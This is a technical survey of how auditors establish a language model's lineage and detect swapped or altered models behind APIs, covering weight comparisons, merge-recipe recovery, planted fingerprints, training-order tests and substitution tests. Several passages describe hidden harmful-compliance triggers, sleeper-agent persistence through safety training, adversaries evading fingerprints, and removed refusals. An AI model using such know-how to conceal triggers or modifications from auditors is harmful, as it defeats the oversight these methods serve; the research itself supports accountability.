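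The tool failed to identify the parent of SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers. It reported only that the layer counts differed. It also has trouble telling a light fine-tune from a quantised copy, since each may change the weights by a similar amount. That would matter to an auditor checking whether anyone has trained the model since its safety test.

### Recovering the recipe of a merge

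The same samples can show how much of each parent went into a merged model. Most merging methods combine weights in fixed proportions, at least approximately, so a sample from the merged model is the same mixture of the parents' samples:

y ≈ α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂, with α₀ + α₁ + α₂ = 1

Here y is the merged model, x₁ and x₂ are its parents, and x₀ is the original model from which both parents descend. The method, constrained least squares, finds the proportions that give the smallest squared error.

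Without the condition that the proportions add up to 1, the answer would be unreliable, because x₀, x₁ and x₂ are nearly identical. With it, the equation becomes

y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀)

and compares only the changes that fine-tuning made, which usually point in quite different directions. Suppose x₀ is (10, 10), the parents are (11, 10) and (10, 12), and the merged model is (10.6, 10.8). The changes are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0.6, 0.8), so the proportions are 0.6 and 0.4.

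Bin Adil and Aamir checked the method against published recipes. Monarch-7B merges three models in the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the method estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The tool still did not classify Monarch as a merge, because using all three parents reduced the error by only 22% compared with using the best one alone. An ordinary fine-tune can show a reduction of about 25% by chance, so the tool requires 30%. The auditor also has to supply the right candidates. If the list includes a grandparent but leaves out the true parent, the calculation still returns proportions, but they do not describe any recipe.

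A similar calculation exposed an undisclosed merge in June 2026. The city government of Rio de Janeiro had released Rio 3.5 Open 397B, describing it as its own further training of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Nex-AGI, which had trained its own model, Nex-N2-Pro, from the same Qwen model, compared the three sets of weights. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026) explains that Nex-AGI tested the equation

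Rio − Qwen ≈ α(Nex − Qwen)

for each matrix. The values of α were consistently between about 0.57 and 0.59, and the two sides had cosine similarities of 0.98 or more. Two separately trained models would be very unlikely to produce such a result.

The city's revised model card, prefeitura-rio's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, acknowledges the merge and says that staff uploaded the merged model by mistake instead of a final version with further training. AkitaOnRails notes that an interested party did the analysis and that nobody had yet reproduced it independently, though anyone with the three files could. If the analysis is right, the released model contained 57% to 59% of every change Nex-AGI had made to Qwen, including any safety training.

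### Family trees and the direction of descent

Researchers can also use the distances between the weights of many models to draw a family tree. Suppose a developer fine-tunes A to make B, then fine-tunes B to make C, and the two updates are perpendicular and have length 1. The squared distances are 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C. These distances place B between A and C in the tree, but they would be the same if the developer had started with C, then made B and then A, or had made both A and C from B.

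Similarity scores are also symmetric, so they can establish shared ancestry but not who copied whom. Even the Rio equation doesn't establish direction, because it would also hold if Nex-AGI had started with Rio's model and pushed its changes further from Qwen. The city's admission ruled this out. MoTHer and Model Atlas, two projects that Bin Adil and Aamir describe, assign a direction of descent by making assumptions about how model families are structured. Both have difficulty with undocumented merges because a model with two parents doesn't fit into an ordinary tree.

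Some operations reveal which of two related models descends from the other, because they discard information that nobody can recover from the later model. Rounding full-precision weights to 4 bits loses digits, and pruning removes neurons. For ordinary fine-tuning, the best evidence is a series of saved checkpoints leading back to random weights, along with training logs. Upstage presented both. Release dates help less, because a company may have held a model privately for months before publishing it. Signed records made during training would be stronger evidence than any of these.

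False claims of parenthood are a further problem. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, consider someone who obtains a model's grandparent and presents it as the parent to gain credit. They propose building a third model from the weights

θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

where θ_P is the claimed parent, θ_C is the child and θ₀ is the parent's own starting weights. This third model should contain what the child lost or changed. If the claim is true, its responses and the child's should together account for the parent's. The check requires a trusted copy of θ₀, which a hosting platform would have to keep. By their own theorem, passing is a necessary condition for parenthood, so a failure rules out a claimed parent but a pass does not prove the claim.

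### What the difference between checkpoints reveals

Once auditors know a model's parent, they can subtract one set of weights from the other and study the change itself. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split the difference between two matrices into simpler parts:

W_after − W_before = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

This is a singular value decomposition. Each part of the change pairs a direction v in the layer's input with a direction u in its output, and σ measures the size of that part. The parts are listed from largest to smallest, and a LoRA update has only a few of them.

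The researchers found that the leading directions often correspond to behaviour the model learned in fine-tuning. They take the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer and record how strongly the model's internal signals line up with them during ordinary conversations. They then flag any reading outside the usual range. They don't need to know what the fine-tuning data contained.

Researchers tested this method on models with hidden triggers, phrases that make a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged at least 93% of the responses to prompts with a trigger, and in the ninth it flagged 67%. The false alarm rate on ordinary conversations stayed below 1%. In three models that had gone through unlearning, the method flagged 36%, 91% and 95% of questions about the removed knowledge. The changes that penalties make to the weights are therefore easy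 to detect in some cases and harder in others.

Zhong and Raghunathan then ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had another model label what activated each direction. Refusals appeared in the labels for 5.5% of Llama's directions, 5.4% of Qwen's and 1.6% of OLMo's. Emoji appeared in the labels for 26 of Qwen's directions, two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The count is at best a rough guide to behaviour, since OLMo had fewer emoji directions than Llama but used emoji more.

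An auditor could use the method to see what a developer changed after a safety test and decide which tests to repeat. But the audit can find only behaviour that occurs in the sample conversations, so it will miss a secret trigger that appears in none of them.

### False accusations and distilled students

Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst error a lineage tool can make. The risk of one grows with the number of comparisons. Their reference collection contains 37 original models. If each comparison had an independent 1% chance of a false match, a model descended from none of them would have a 31% chance of at least one false match when checked against all 37.

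A dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE shows how hard it is to interpret a single similarity figure. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI published *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025). The paper measures the spread of the weights in four attention matrices at every layer and compares the resulting curves. Pangu's curves had a correlation of 0.927 with those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, while unrelated models usually score 0.3 to 0.7. zhangxinyue (2025) reported in TMTPost that the accusers had also found a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code.

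The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that the lab denied the claim, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. The accusers' analysis later disappeared from GitHub, and no neutral party reran it.

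The correlation justified an investigation but did not prove copying. The curves reduce each matrix to one number, so the comparison uses only a few dozen points per curve. Similar designs or training methods might also produce similar curves. The copyright notice is evidence about code, which a company can reuse without reusing any weights. A comparison of individual neurons or access to early Pangu checkpoints would have been more informative.

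A method for establishing descent should classify a distilled student that starts from fresh random weights as unrelated to its teacher, as happened in Thakur and Khoury's tests. The student has inherited no weights, so the teacher's safety tests don't cover it. A method that counted such students as descendants would be detecting similar behaviour, and might also lead to accusations against developers who had only trained on similar data.

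Many student models start from an existing open model instead, and their weights will look related to that model's. If the teacher came from the same open model, the student and teacher will look related too, even if no distillation took place. Weights therefore cannot settle an accusation of distillation like the one Anthropic made against three Chinese laboratories. Such an accusation has to rest on account records or on similarities in the models' outputs.

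## Inferring descent from a model's outputs

Companies offer many models only through a website or an API, which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers. An auditor who suspects that such a model descends from a particular parent can't compare weights and has to look for traces of the parent in the answers. Some similarity between the two models' answers proves little, because unrelated models often answer alike. The auditor needs to know how much similarity to expect between unrelated models, or to find a trace that an unrelated model would be unlikely to show.

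### Agreement compared with unrelated models

Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour alone, so a descendant should agree with its parent more often than with other models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this expectation into a test. The auditor sends the same short random prompts to the suspect, the candidate parent and several unrelated control models. The prompts avoid openings that any model would complete the same way, such as "To be or not to". For each comparison the auditor computes μ, the share of prompts on which the two models give the same next token, and then

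z = (μ_parent − μ_control) / √(2m(1 − m)/T)

where T is the number of prompts and m is the average of the two shares. Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate parent on 62% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 54%. Then z is 3.6, and chance alone would produce such a lead with a probability of about 0.00015. With only 100 prompts, z would be 1.1 and the same lead would mean little. The candidate has to beat every control, under thresholds that allow for the number of comparisons.

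Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 public models. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true descendants. On the collection of smaller models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of descendants found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of correct matches from 95% to 92%. With enough prompts, the test picks up slight similarities from shared training data. At 10,000 prompts, even 56% agreement with the candidate against 54% with a control would be statistically significant. The p-value only establishes that the suspect resembles the candidate more than it resembles the controls, and the auditor has to argue separately that descent is the reason.

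That argument depends on which models are used as controls. With four controls picked at random, only 55% of reported matches were correct in one collection and fewer than 10% in the other, which included many specialised models. Two independent coding models will agree on a lot of code, and if all the controls are general chatbots, that agreement looks like descent.

The format of the prompts also affects the results, and an auditor testing a commercial chatbot can rarely choose it. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, tested several methods on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. They measured how often a related pair scored higher than an unrelated one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The next-token test scored 0.988 when every model received plain text, but 0.556 when each received the format its developers recommend, which for many is a chat format.

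The paper's own method, Stemma, tests whether a suspect model makes the same mistakes as its possible parent. It uses 40 multiple-choice questions, selected from 3,000, that the parent reliably gets wrong and on which an unrelated model seldom picks the same wrong option. The suspect answers each question several times with the options in a different order, and Stemma counts how often the suspect gives the parent's answer. In one comparison, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the parent's wrong answer on 39 of the 40 questions, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10. At a threshold that would falsely match 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma identified 87.8% of related pairs and the next-token test identified 19.4%.

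A 1% error rate is still a problem for anyone screening many models. If 10 models out of 1,000 descend from the parent, Stemma would flag about 9 of them along with about 10 unrelated ones, so more than half of the accusations would be false. Zhang and colleagues advise against basing an accusation on a score alone. Like Nikolić and colleagues, they also assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade the test.

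### Traces of the training order

Language models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) uses this pattern as evidence that one model descends from another. The parent model's developer takes a random sample of training passages, obtains the probability that the suspected descendant assigns to each, and calculates the rank correlation, ρ, between those probabilities and the passages' positions in the training order.

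Developers normally shuffle their training data, so a model from a separate training run would favour the passages that came late in the parent's run only by chance, even if it learned from the same texts. Shared data, the main source of false matches in agreement tests, therefore can't cause one here, and the p-values are exact.

The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. For a small correlation over n passages, the test statistic is roughly

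t ≈ ρ√n

When ρ = 0.01, 10,000 passages give a t of 1, which could easily happen by chance, and a million give a t of 10, which almost never would. Some passages are easier than others for any model to predict, and correcting for this with an unrelated reference model reduced the text needed about tenfold.

The test gave p-values of at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of Pythia and OLMo, two families with public training data. Three of the weakest results came from small Pythia descendants, whose fine-tuning had hidden their origin but also made them much worse at predicting the original training text. After long further training, detection required running more text through the model. One OLMo model still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ after 544 billion more tokens of training, but the test had to run 64 million tokens through it. Another, after 2,300 billion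 more, required 256 million tokens for a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

The test also exposed an error in a model's documentation. One Pythia model was supposedly trained on deduplicated data, but it matched the training order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

The auditor doesn't need an API that reports probabilities, since Kuditipudi and colleagues could estimate them well enough from the model's answers. The training order is harder to get, because most developers keep their data private. The researchers suggest that a developer disclose the order of one harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can check the result.

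Descent is harder to infer when the auditor has only a text, such as a suspected bot's posts, and can't query the model behind it. Counting the phrases that the text shares with early and late training data took several hundred thousand tokens to give a clear result. A second method needed only a few hundred tokens. The researchers repeated the last part of a small model's training on reshuffled data, then checked which version of the model gave the text the highest probability. This method stopped working once the model had been fine-tuned on about 1% as many documents as its pre-training used.

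### Secret prompts with planted answers

A developer who expects copying can plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give particular answers to secret prompts. The developer can later send those prompts to a suspect model.

Suppose there are ten secret prompts, and an unrelated model has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of giving the planted answer to each. The probability of exactly four matches is

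210 × 0.001⁴ × 0.999⁶ ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 2 in 10 billion, where 210 is the number of ways to choose four prompts out of ten. Including the chance of five or more matches barely changes the figure. A developer can therefore lose six of the ten answers to later fine-tuning and still have overwhelming evidence.

The calculation depends heavily on the matches being independent. If the ten prompts were rewordings of one question, a model that matched one would probably match the rest, and the probability of a false match would be close to 1 in 1,000. Even a rare common cause would account for most of that probability. If one unrelated model in 100,000 had learned the whole list from a web page, the chance of a false match would be at least 1 in 100,000, nearly 50,000 times the calculated figure.

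Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, make the matches independent by choosing each answer at random. For every prompt they list k plausible but uncommon next tokens and secretly pick one. An unrelated model can't know which they picked, so its chance of matching is at most 1/k on each prompt, however much it resembles the parent in other ways. With M prompts and a requirement of m matches, where m is more than M/k,

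chance of a false match ≤ exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

They used k = 3, so a match on one prompt is weak evidence, but the probability of 60 matches out of 100 by chance is at most about 7 in 10 million.

The guarantee disappears if the secret leaks, because someone who knows the prompts can block them or train another model to give the planted answers. Using a prompt can also reveal it, since the company running the suspect model may see it in its logs. Nasery and colleagues therefore assume that each prompt works only once. That is one reason to plant many, and they put 24,576 into Llama-3.1-8B with little loss of ability. A dishonest claimant could also collect odd answers that a model already gives and pretend to have planted them. The developer can prevent this by deriving the planted answers from a cryptographic key that it can reveal later.

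### Why some fingerprints outlast refusals

Some planted answers survive the same kind of fine-tuning that weakens refusals. The usual explanation is that fine-tuning changes how a model responds to prompts like those in its training data, and the secret prompts are strings of random words that resemble nothing in ordinary data. Refusals are more vulnerable because they depend mostly on the opening words of a response, which every example in an instruction dataset trains.

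Two results fit this explanation. Nasery and colleagues found that random planted answers survived better when the prompts that triggered them were made of random words rather than ordinary English sentences. *UTF* (2024) used prompts made of tokens that appeared rarely in the models' training data, and the planted answers survived fine-tuning in Llama 2, Vicuna and AmberChat.

But the prompts aren't the only thing that affects whether planted answers survive. The table shows the share of 1,024 planted answers that Llama-3.1-8B still gave after fine-tuning on Alpaca. All the prompts were ordinary English. The last column is for models that Nasery and colleagues also trained to keep their other abilities when they planted the answers.

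| Planted answers | No protection of other abilities | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.8% | 8.9% |
| Plausible but uncommon | 97.1% | 77% |

Both rows use the same kind of prompt, so the rarity of the prompts can't explain the difference between the rows. Nasery and colleagues suggest that plausible answers last longer because they are closer to what the model would write anyway.

Strange prompts have also failed to protect a fingerprint. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) reported that models often still gave the planted answer after extensive fine-tuning, although answers taught through LoRA were easier to erase. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues retested the approach with random strings as prompts in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025). They fine-tuned three models in six ways each, and detection remained fully reliable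 in only one of the 18 cases. The scheme from Nasery and colleagues also passed in only one case, a much worse result than the table suggests. The two studies used different models, fine-tuning settings and detection standards, which may explain some of the gap. Neither scheme survived the removal of half the model's weights, and in some models a short system prompt could hide one of them.

Gloaguen and colleagues propose a fingerprint without individual secret prompts. At each step of an answer, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and they train the model to favour green ones slightly whenever it receives a prompt in French. If half of all tokens are green, the evidence in n tokens of text is approximately

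z = (share of green tokens − 0.5) / (0.5/√n)

Suppose fine-tuning has weakened the preference until only 52% of tokens are green. One answer of 200 tokens gives a z of 0.6, which is too low to count as evidence, but 1,000 such answers together give a z of about 18. This fingerprint passed all 18 fine-tuning tests. It even survived fine-tuning on French conversations, which contain the prompts that trigger it, so its survival can't depend on later training avoiding those prompts.

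The comparison with refusals is also less surprising than it sounds, because a fingerprint can still identify a model after losing several of its planted answers, whereas a refusal that works 60% of the time has largely failed. If each of ten planted answers has an independent 60% chance of surviving, at least four survive about 95% of the time, which is enough for the auditor to identify the model.

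Research on hidden triggers suggests a rival explanation. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that triggered behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. *Conditional misalignment* also describes work by Lasnier and colleagues, in which triggers that changed the language of a model's answers acted largely through the parts of the network that normally determine the output language. If a planted response relies on parts of the network that the model uses all the time, later training may do little to disturb it. However, this finding concerns one kind of trigger, and nobody has shown that it applies to fingerprints in general. On present evidence, rare prompts help a fingerprint survive but are neither necessary nor sufficient.

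Merging also weakens fingerprints. When a fingerprinted model was averaged equally with the chat version of Llama, 61% of the answers planted by Nasery and colleagues remained. When it contributed only a fifth of the mixture, about 11% did. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that an adversary could bypass most existing schemes while keeping the model useful. A missing fingerprint is therefore poor evidence that a model is independent.

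### Reconstructing a family tree

Agreement between outputs, like similarity between weights, doesn't show which model came first. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) infer the order from the tasks developers fine-tuned each model on. Training on a task raises the probability a model assigns to that task's examples, and the model's descendants tend to inherit the increase.

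The auditor must be able to get the probability a model gives each token in any chosen answer to any prompt. This takes more access than a text-only service provides, but doesn't require the weights. The auditor needs this access to every model in the tree, and must also know the original model at the root and have a list of tasks that covers all the fine-tuning. The method can't handle merged models.

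For each pair of models and each task, the auditor computes δ, the average log-probability that the possible child gives to the task's answers minus the average that the possible parent gives. A true child differs from its parent by one round of training, so it should show a clear rise on one task and almost no change on the others. The score for a possible parent is

score = largest δ − max(second-largest δ, size of the most negative δ)

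In a made-up example, a developer fine-tunes the root on mathematics to make A. The developer then trains one copy of A on translation to make B and another on summaries to make C. The table shows the scores of three possible parents for B.

| Possible parent of B | δ, mathematics | δ, translation | δ, summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Root | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
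| C | 0 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.1 |

A is the best candidate for B's parent because it explains B in a single step. If the auditor tried B as the parent of A instead, translation would fall by 0.8 and the score would be −0.8, so B must descend from A. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models each. When the auditor had the actual fine-tuning examples, the method identified the correct parent for 74% of models, compared with 62% for a method based on similar outputs and about 17% for guessing in a seven-model tree. When the auditor had only other examples of the same tasks, which is all an outsider will usually have, accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 51% for the method based on similar outputs.

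Some results were much worse than the average. On trees grown from Llama-3.1-8B, the method was right only 23% of the time with the other examples, worse than the 33% an auditor would get by naming the root as every model's parent. The main reason for the decline seems to be that models partly remember the individual examples they trained on. That memory shows up in descendants, while a general improvement at the task is much harder to trace back through two generations. Distances between weights recovered every link in these trees, though not its direction.

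### Imitation, heavy training and penalties

Distillation is the most serious source of false matches, but some tests are more exposed to it than others. Stemma's test relies on a parent's characteristic mistakes, which a student may well copy, and its benchmark counts distilled models as relatives. A small p-value in the training-order test rules out independence from the parent's training run, but a student of that parent isn't independent of it either. Nasery and colleagues note that a statistical watermark, like the one in the French answers, can pass from a teacher to a student. Secret prompts are probably safer evidence of shared weights, since a student that never saw them has little chance to learn the planted answers.

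Heavy training causes the opposite error. In the two collections that Nikolić and colleagues tested, some other model resembled the descendant more than its true parent did in 7% and 11% of cases. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its real descendant. Comparing outputs may therefore be most useful for justifying a demand for better evidence. Shang and colleagues imagine an owner who first compares outputs to identify a suspect model, then requests its weights through legal channels.

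Correctly matching a model to its parent doesn't show that the parent's penalties still work. If someone removes the refusals from a copy of Llama, the copy will probably still make Llama's characteristic mistakes and show traces of the order in which Llama saw its training data.

Knowing a model's parent helps an auditor find the model's weaknesses. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that attack prompts developed on a pre-trained model work better against its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed on unrelated models do. An auditor who has found the parent can start with the attacks that work on it.

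## Detecting a swapped or altered model behind an API

A customer who pays for a named model needs to know whether the answers come from exactly that model. A provider can roll back to an earlier checkpoint, load a quantised copy or send requests to a cheaper model without changing the name. Fingerprints and other traces of descent can show that two models share an ancestor, but they detect these changes poorly because the best of them survive small changes to the weights. A test for substitution should react to small changes, because a safety test covers only the weights that the tester examined.

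Some companies that resell access to well-known models substitute other models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit cited in *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found that 11 of 24 such services failed an identity check. In one kind of swap, customers who asked for GPT-5 got GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

### Comparing answers with the claimed weights

If the claimed model is open-weight, an auditor can run it and compare its answers with the service's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. They took 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked both the reference model and the service to continue each one about ten times, for up to 50 tokens. The similarity k of two continuations is the number of positions at which they match. The distance between the two sets of answers, called the maximum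 mean discrepancy, is

D = average k within the reference set + average k within the service's set − 2 × average k between the sets

Suppose two continuations match at 12 positions on average when they come from the same source and at 10 when they come from different sources. Then D = 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. If the two models were the same, D would be close to 0. To find out how large D gets by chance, the auditor computes it many times with both sets drawn from the reference model.

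With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. It could also detect fine-tuning after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An auditor may therefore notice a change without knowing what the model was fine-tuned on.

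In the summer of 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each offering one of four Llama models through one of nine companies. They flagged 11 whose answers differed from those of Meta's published weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers were also less varied than expected, which a change in settings could cause without a change of model. Co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed, as the paper discloses.

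Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one answer per prompt from the service. They send 100 prompts taken from real conversations and generate 100 reference answers to each. Every answer gets a score for how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens its words stand, on average, on a logarithmic scale. If the service's answer scores higher than 93 of the 100 reference answers, its rank is 0.93. When the models match, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test measures how far n sorted ranks r₁ to rₙ depart from an even spread:

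ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Four evenly spread ranks (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give the minimum, 0.02. Ranks of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38, because the service's answers are consistently less typical than the reference model's.

Zhu and colleagues measured statistical power at every share of swapped answers from 0 to 100% and averaged the results. For a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B, average power was 0.39 with their test and 0.21 with the maximum mean discrepancy. Neither test could detect 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral, where average power was at most 0.09. This failure matters less than it might because, in the unlearning experiments, 8-bit storage was far less likely than 4-bit storage to restore what training had removed.

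### Honest changes that look like a swap

The same weights can produce different answers on different hardware. Different types of graphics processor round numbers slightly differently, and the result for one request can depend on which other requests the server is handling at the same time. When Zhu and colleagues moved a model from one type of processor to another, the maximum mean discrepancy test flagged it in 8% to 14% of trials, although the intended rate was 5%. The test also flagged one company's Mistral endpoint every time. That endpoint omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Restoring the space reduced the rate to 21%.

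System prompts cause more trouble, because providers often add their own without telling anyone. Wang and colleagues compared the number of prompt tokens that 75 endpoints reported with the number that the model's official format should produce, and the counts differed for 44% of the endpoints. They then ran five models with unchanged weights under three added system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", and about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. The maximum mean discrepancy test raised false alarms in 10 of these 15 cases, and the rank-based test in 8. The single space triggered the maximum mean discrepancy test for three of the five models.

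Wang and colleagues' own test, AgentProv, raised one false alarm in the 15 cases. It measures which tools a model picks rather than how it words its answers. Each of 20 tasks offers several equally suitable tools, such as three email services, in random order and with descriptions of similar length. The auditor runs each task 50 times on the suspect service and 50 times on a reference, records how often each tool is chosen, and computes the squared distance between the two sets of frequencies. Training seems to give each model stable preferences, which a short system prompt rarely changes.

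AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs of 36 different models and raised no false alarm when it compared each model with itself. The older tests also separated all 630 pairs, so AgentProv's advantage is its tolerance of honest changes. Of nine commercial endpoints, AgentProv accepted seven, the rank-based test two and the maximum mean discrepancy test one, though nobody outside the companies running them knows which verdicts were right.

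A test that tolerates some changes to a model might miss changes that affect safety. Zhu and colleagues' test detected hidden system prompts written to make a model comply with dangerous requests, with an average power of at least 0.86. A test designed to ignore system prompts might miss them. Removing a model's refusals might also leave its tendency to favor certain email services unchanged, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether it does.

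*CertClaim* (2026) traces many false alarms to the shared assumption that the claimed model has one correct configuration. Under this assumption, an authorised variant may look closer to another model, while an unauthorised derivative may look closest to the model it imitates. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance which changes count as legitimate.

### The arithmetic of partial swaps

A provider can also swap only some of the answers. Suppose a share ρ of them comes from a substitute whose average score differs from the genuine model's by δ. The average over all answers then shifts by only ρδ. If individual scores have a standard deviation σ, the average of n answers has a standard error of σ/√n, so a shift of z standard errors requires

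n = (zσ / ρδ)²

With δ equal to half of σ and z = 3, the auditor needs 36 answers to detect a complete swap. If the provider swaps 10% of answers, the shift is a tenth as large, so the auditor needs a hundred times as many answers, or 3,600.

Squared distances, including the maximum mean discrepancy, scale with the square of the share of answers swapped, so a 10% swap produces a hundredth of the distance that a full swap does. Wang and colleagues mixed answers from GPT-4o-mini into a service advertised as GPT-4o, and their results fit this rule closely. Each prediction in the table is the distance measured with no swap, 0.75, plus the square of the swapped share times 5.95, the extra distance from a full swap. All distances are in hundred-thousandths.

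| Share swapped | Measured distance | Predicted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.7 | 6.7 | Yes |
| 80% | 4.5 | 4.6 | Yes |
| 60% | 2.9 | 2.9 | Yes |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.2 | No |
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.3 | No |
| 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 | No |

Wang and colleagues argue that a provider gains little if it has to serve the genuine model so often. But a provider that substitutes a cheaper model on half its requests would pass this test and could save a lot of money.

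### Looking for individual surprising answers

If a provider swaps the model for only some answers, the average barely changes, but each swapped answer is as unusual as it would be in a complete swap. Suppose 0.1% of honest answers are extremely surprising under the claimed model, compared with 30% of a substitute's answers. If 20 out of 200 answers come from the substitute, the auditor should see about six extreme ones, compared with an expected 0.2 from an honest service. The probability that an honest service would produce six or more is below one in ten million. A test of averages would do much worse on the same 200 answers, because even if the substitute's average differed by a full standard deviation, the overall average would shift by only 1.4 standard errors.

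Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, built a test on this idea. The auditor runs each returned answer through the claimed model and computes

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σv)

where the sums run over the tokens of the answer. The surprise s is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the token, H is the surprise expected at that point, and v is its variance. If an answer has a total surprise of 58 when the model's own answers would average 40 with a variance of 25, then z = 18/5 = 3.6.

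An honest provider may use a different temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks among likely tokens. A higher temperature makes every answer more surprising. To correct for this, Mei and colleagues find the temperature that brings the sum of the batch's z scores closest to zero, then count the answers that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, they run the genuine model in 16 to 19 honest configurations, with different temperatures, system prompts, precisions and penalties on repeated words. They set the threshold just high enough that no configuration exceeds it in more than 5% of simulated audits.

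The dataset contains 143,955 answers and cost about $30 to collect. The honest answers came from 26 endpoints offering Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, and the rest came from six substitute models. None of the 26 endpoints triggered a false alarm in more than 6.9% of audits. The table shows how often the test detected a 10% swap with 200 requests. Short answers had up to 30 tokens and long ones up to 400.

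| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

The rank-based and maximum mean discrepancy tests detected none of the 10% swaps they were tried on, but Mei and colleagues had adapted both tests and raised their thresholds to cover the same honest configurations. When they did not fit the temperature, their own test's power fell to zero in three of the four settings for which they report this comparison.

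The substitute that was hardest to detect, Qwen3.6-27B, is the previous release of the claimed model, which is what a rollback would produce. On long answers from its developer's platform, the test detected it in at most 7% of audits, even with 25% of answers swapped and 400 requests. A checkpoint saved just before a penalty would presumably be even closer to the claimed model.

The list of honest configurations also determines which endpoints pass the test. When Mei and colleagues left penalties on repeated words off the list, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers. Their list includes 4-bit weights, so the test is designed to pass quantised copies, and these nearly always passed on short answers. An auditor who worries that 4-bit storage has undone a training-time penalty should take those configurations off the list. The list still leaves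 out some honest services, such as an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, which failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

### Closed models

Outsiders cannot run a closed model's weights, but they can compare a reseller's version with the developer's official one. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models this way, and their test found no difference between the official versions and those on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. The test also told all nine models apart from one another.

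*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares a reseller's answers to five prompts with stored answers from the claimed model. With 50 answers per prompt, the test clearly separated honest service from a complete swap in all 240 combinations of 16 models. In the weakest case, Hy3 answering in place of GLM-5.3, the average p-value was about 0.005. The result may not hold when a reseller swaps only one answer in ten.

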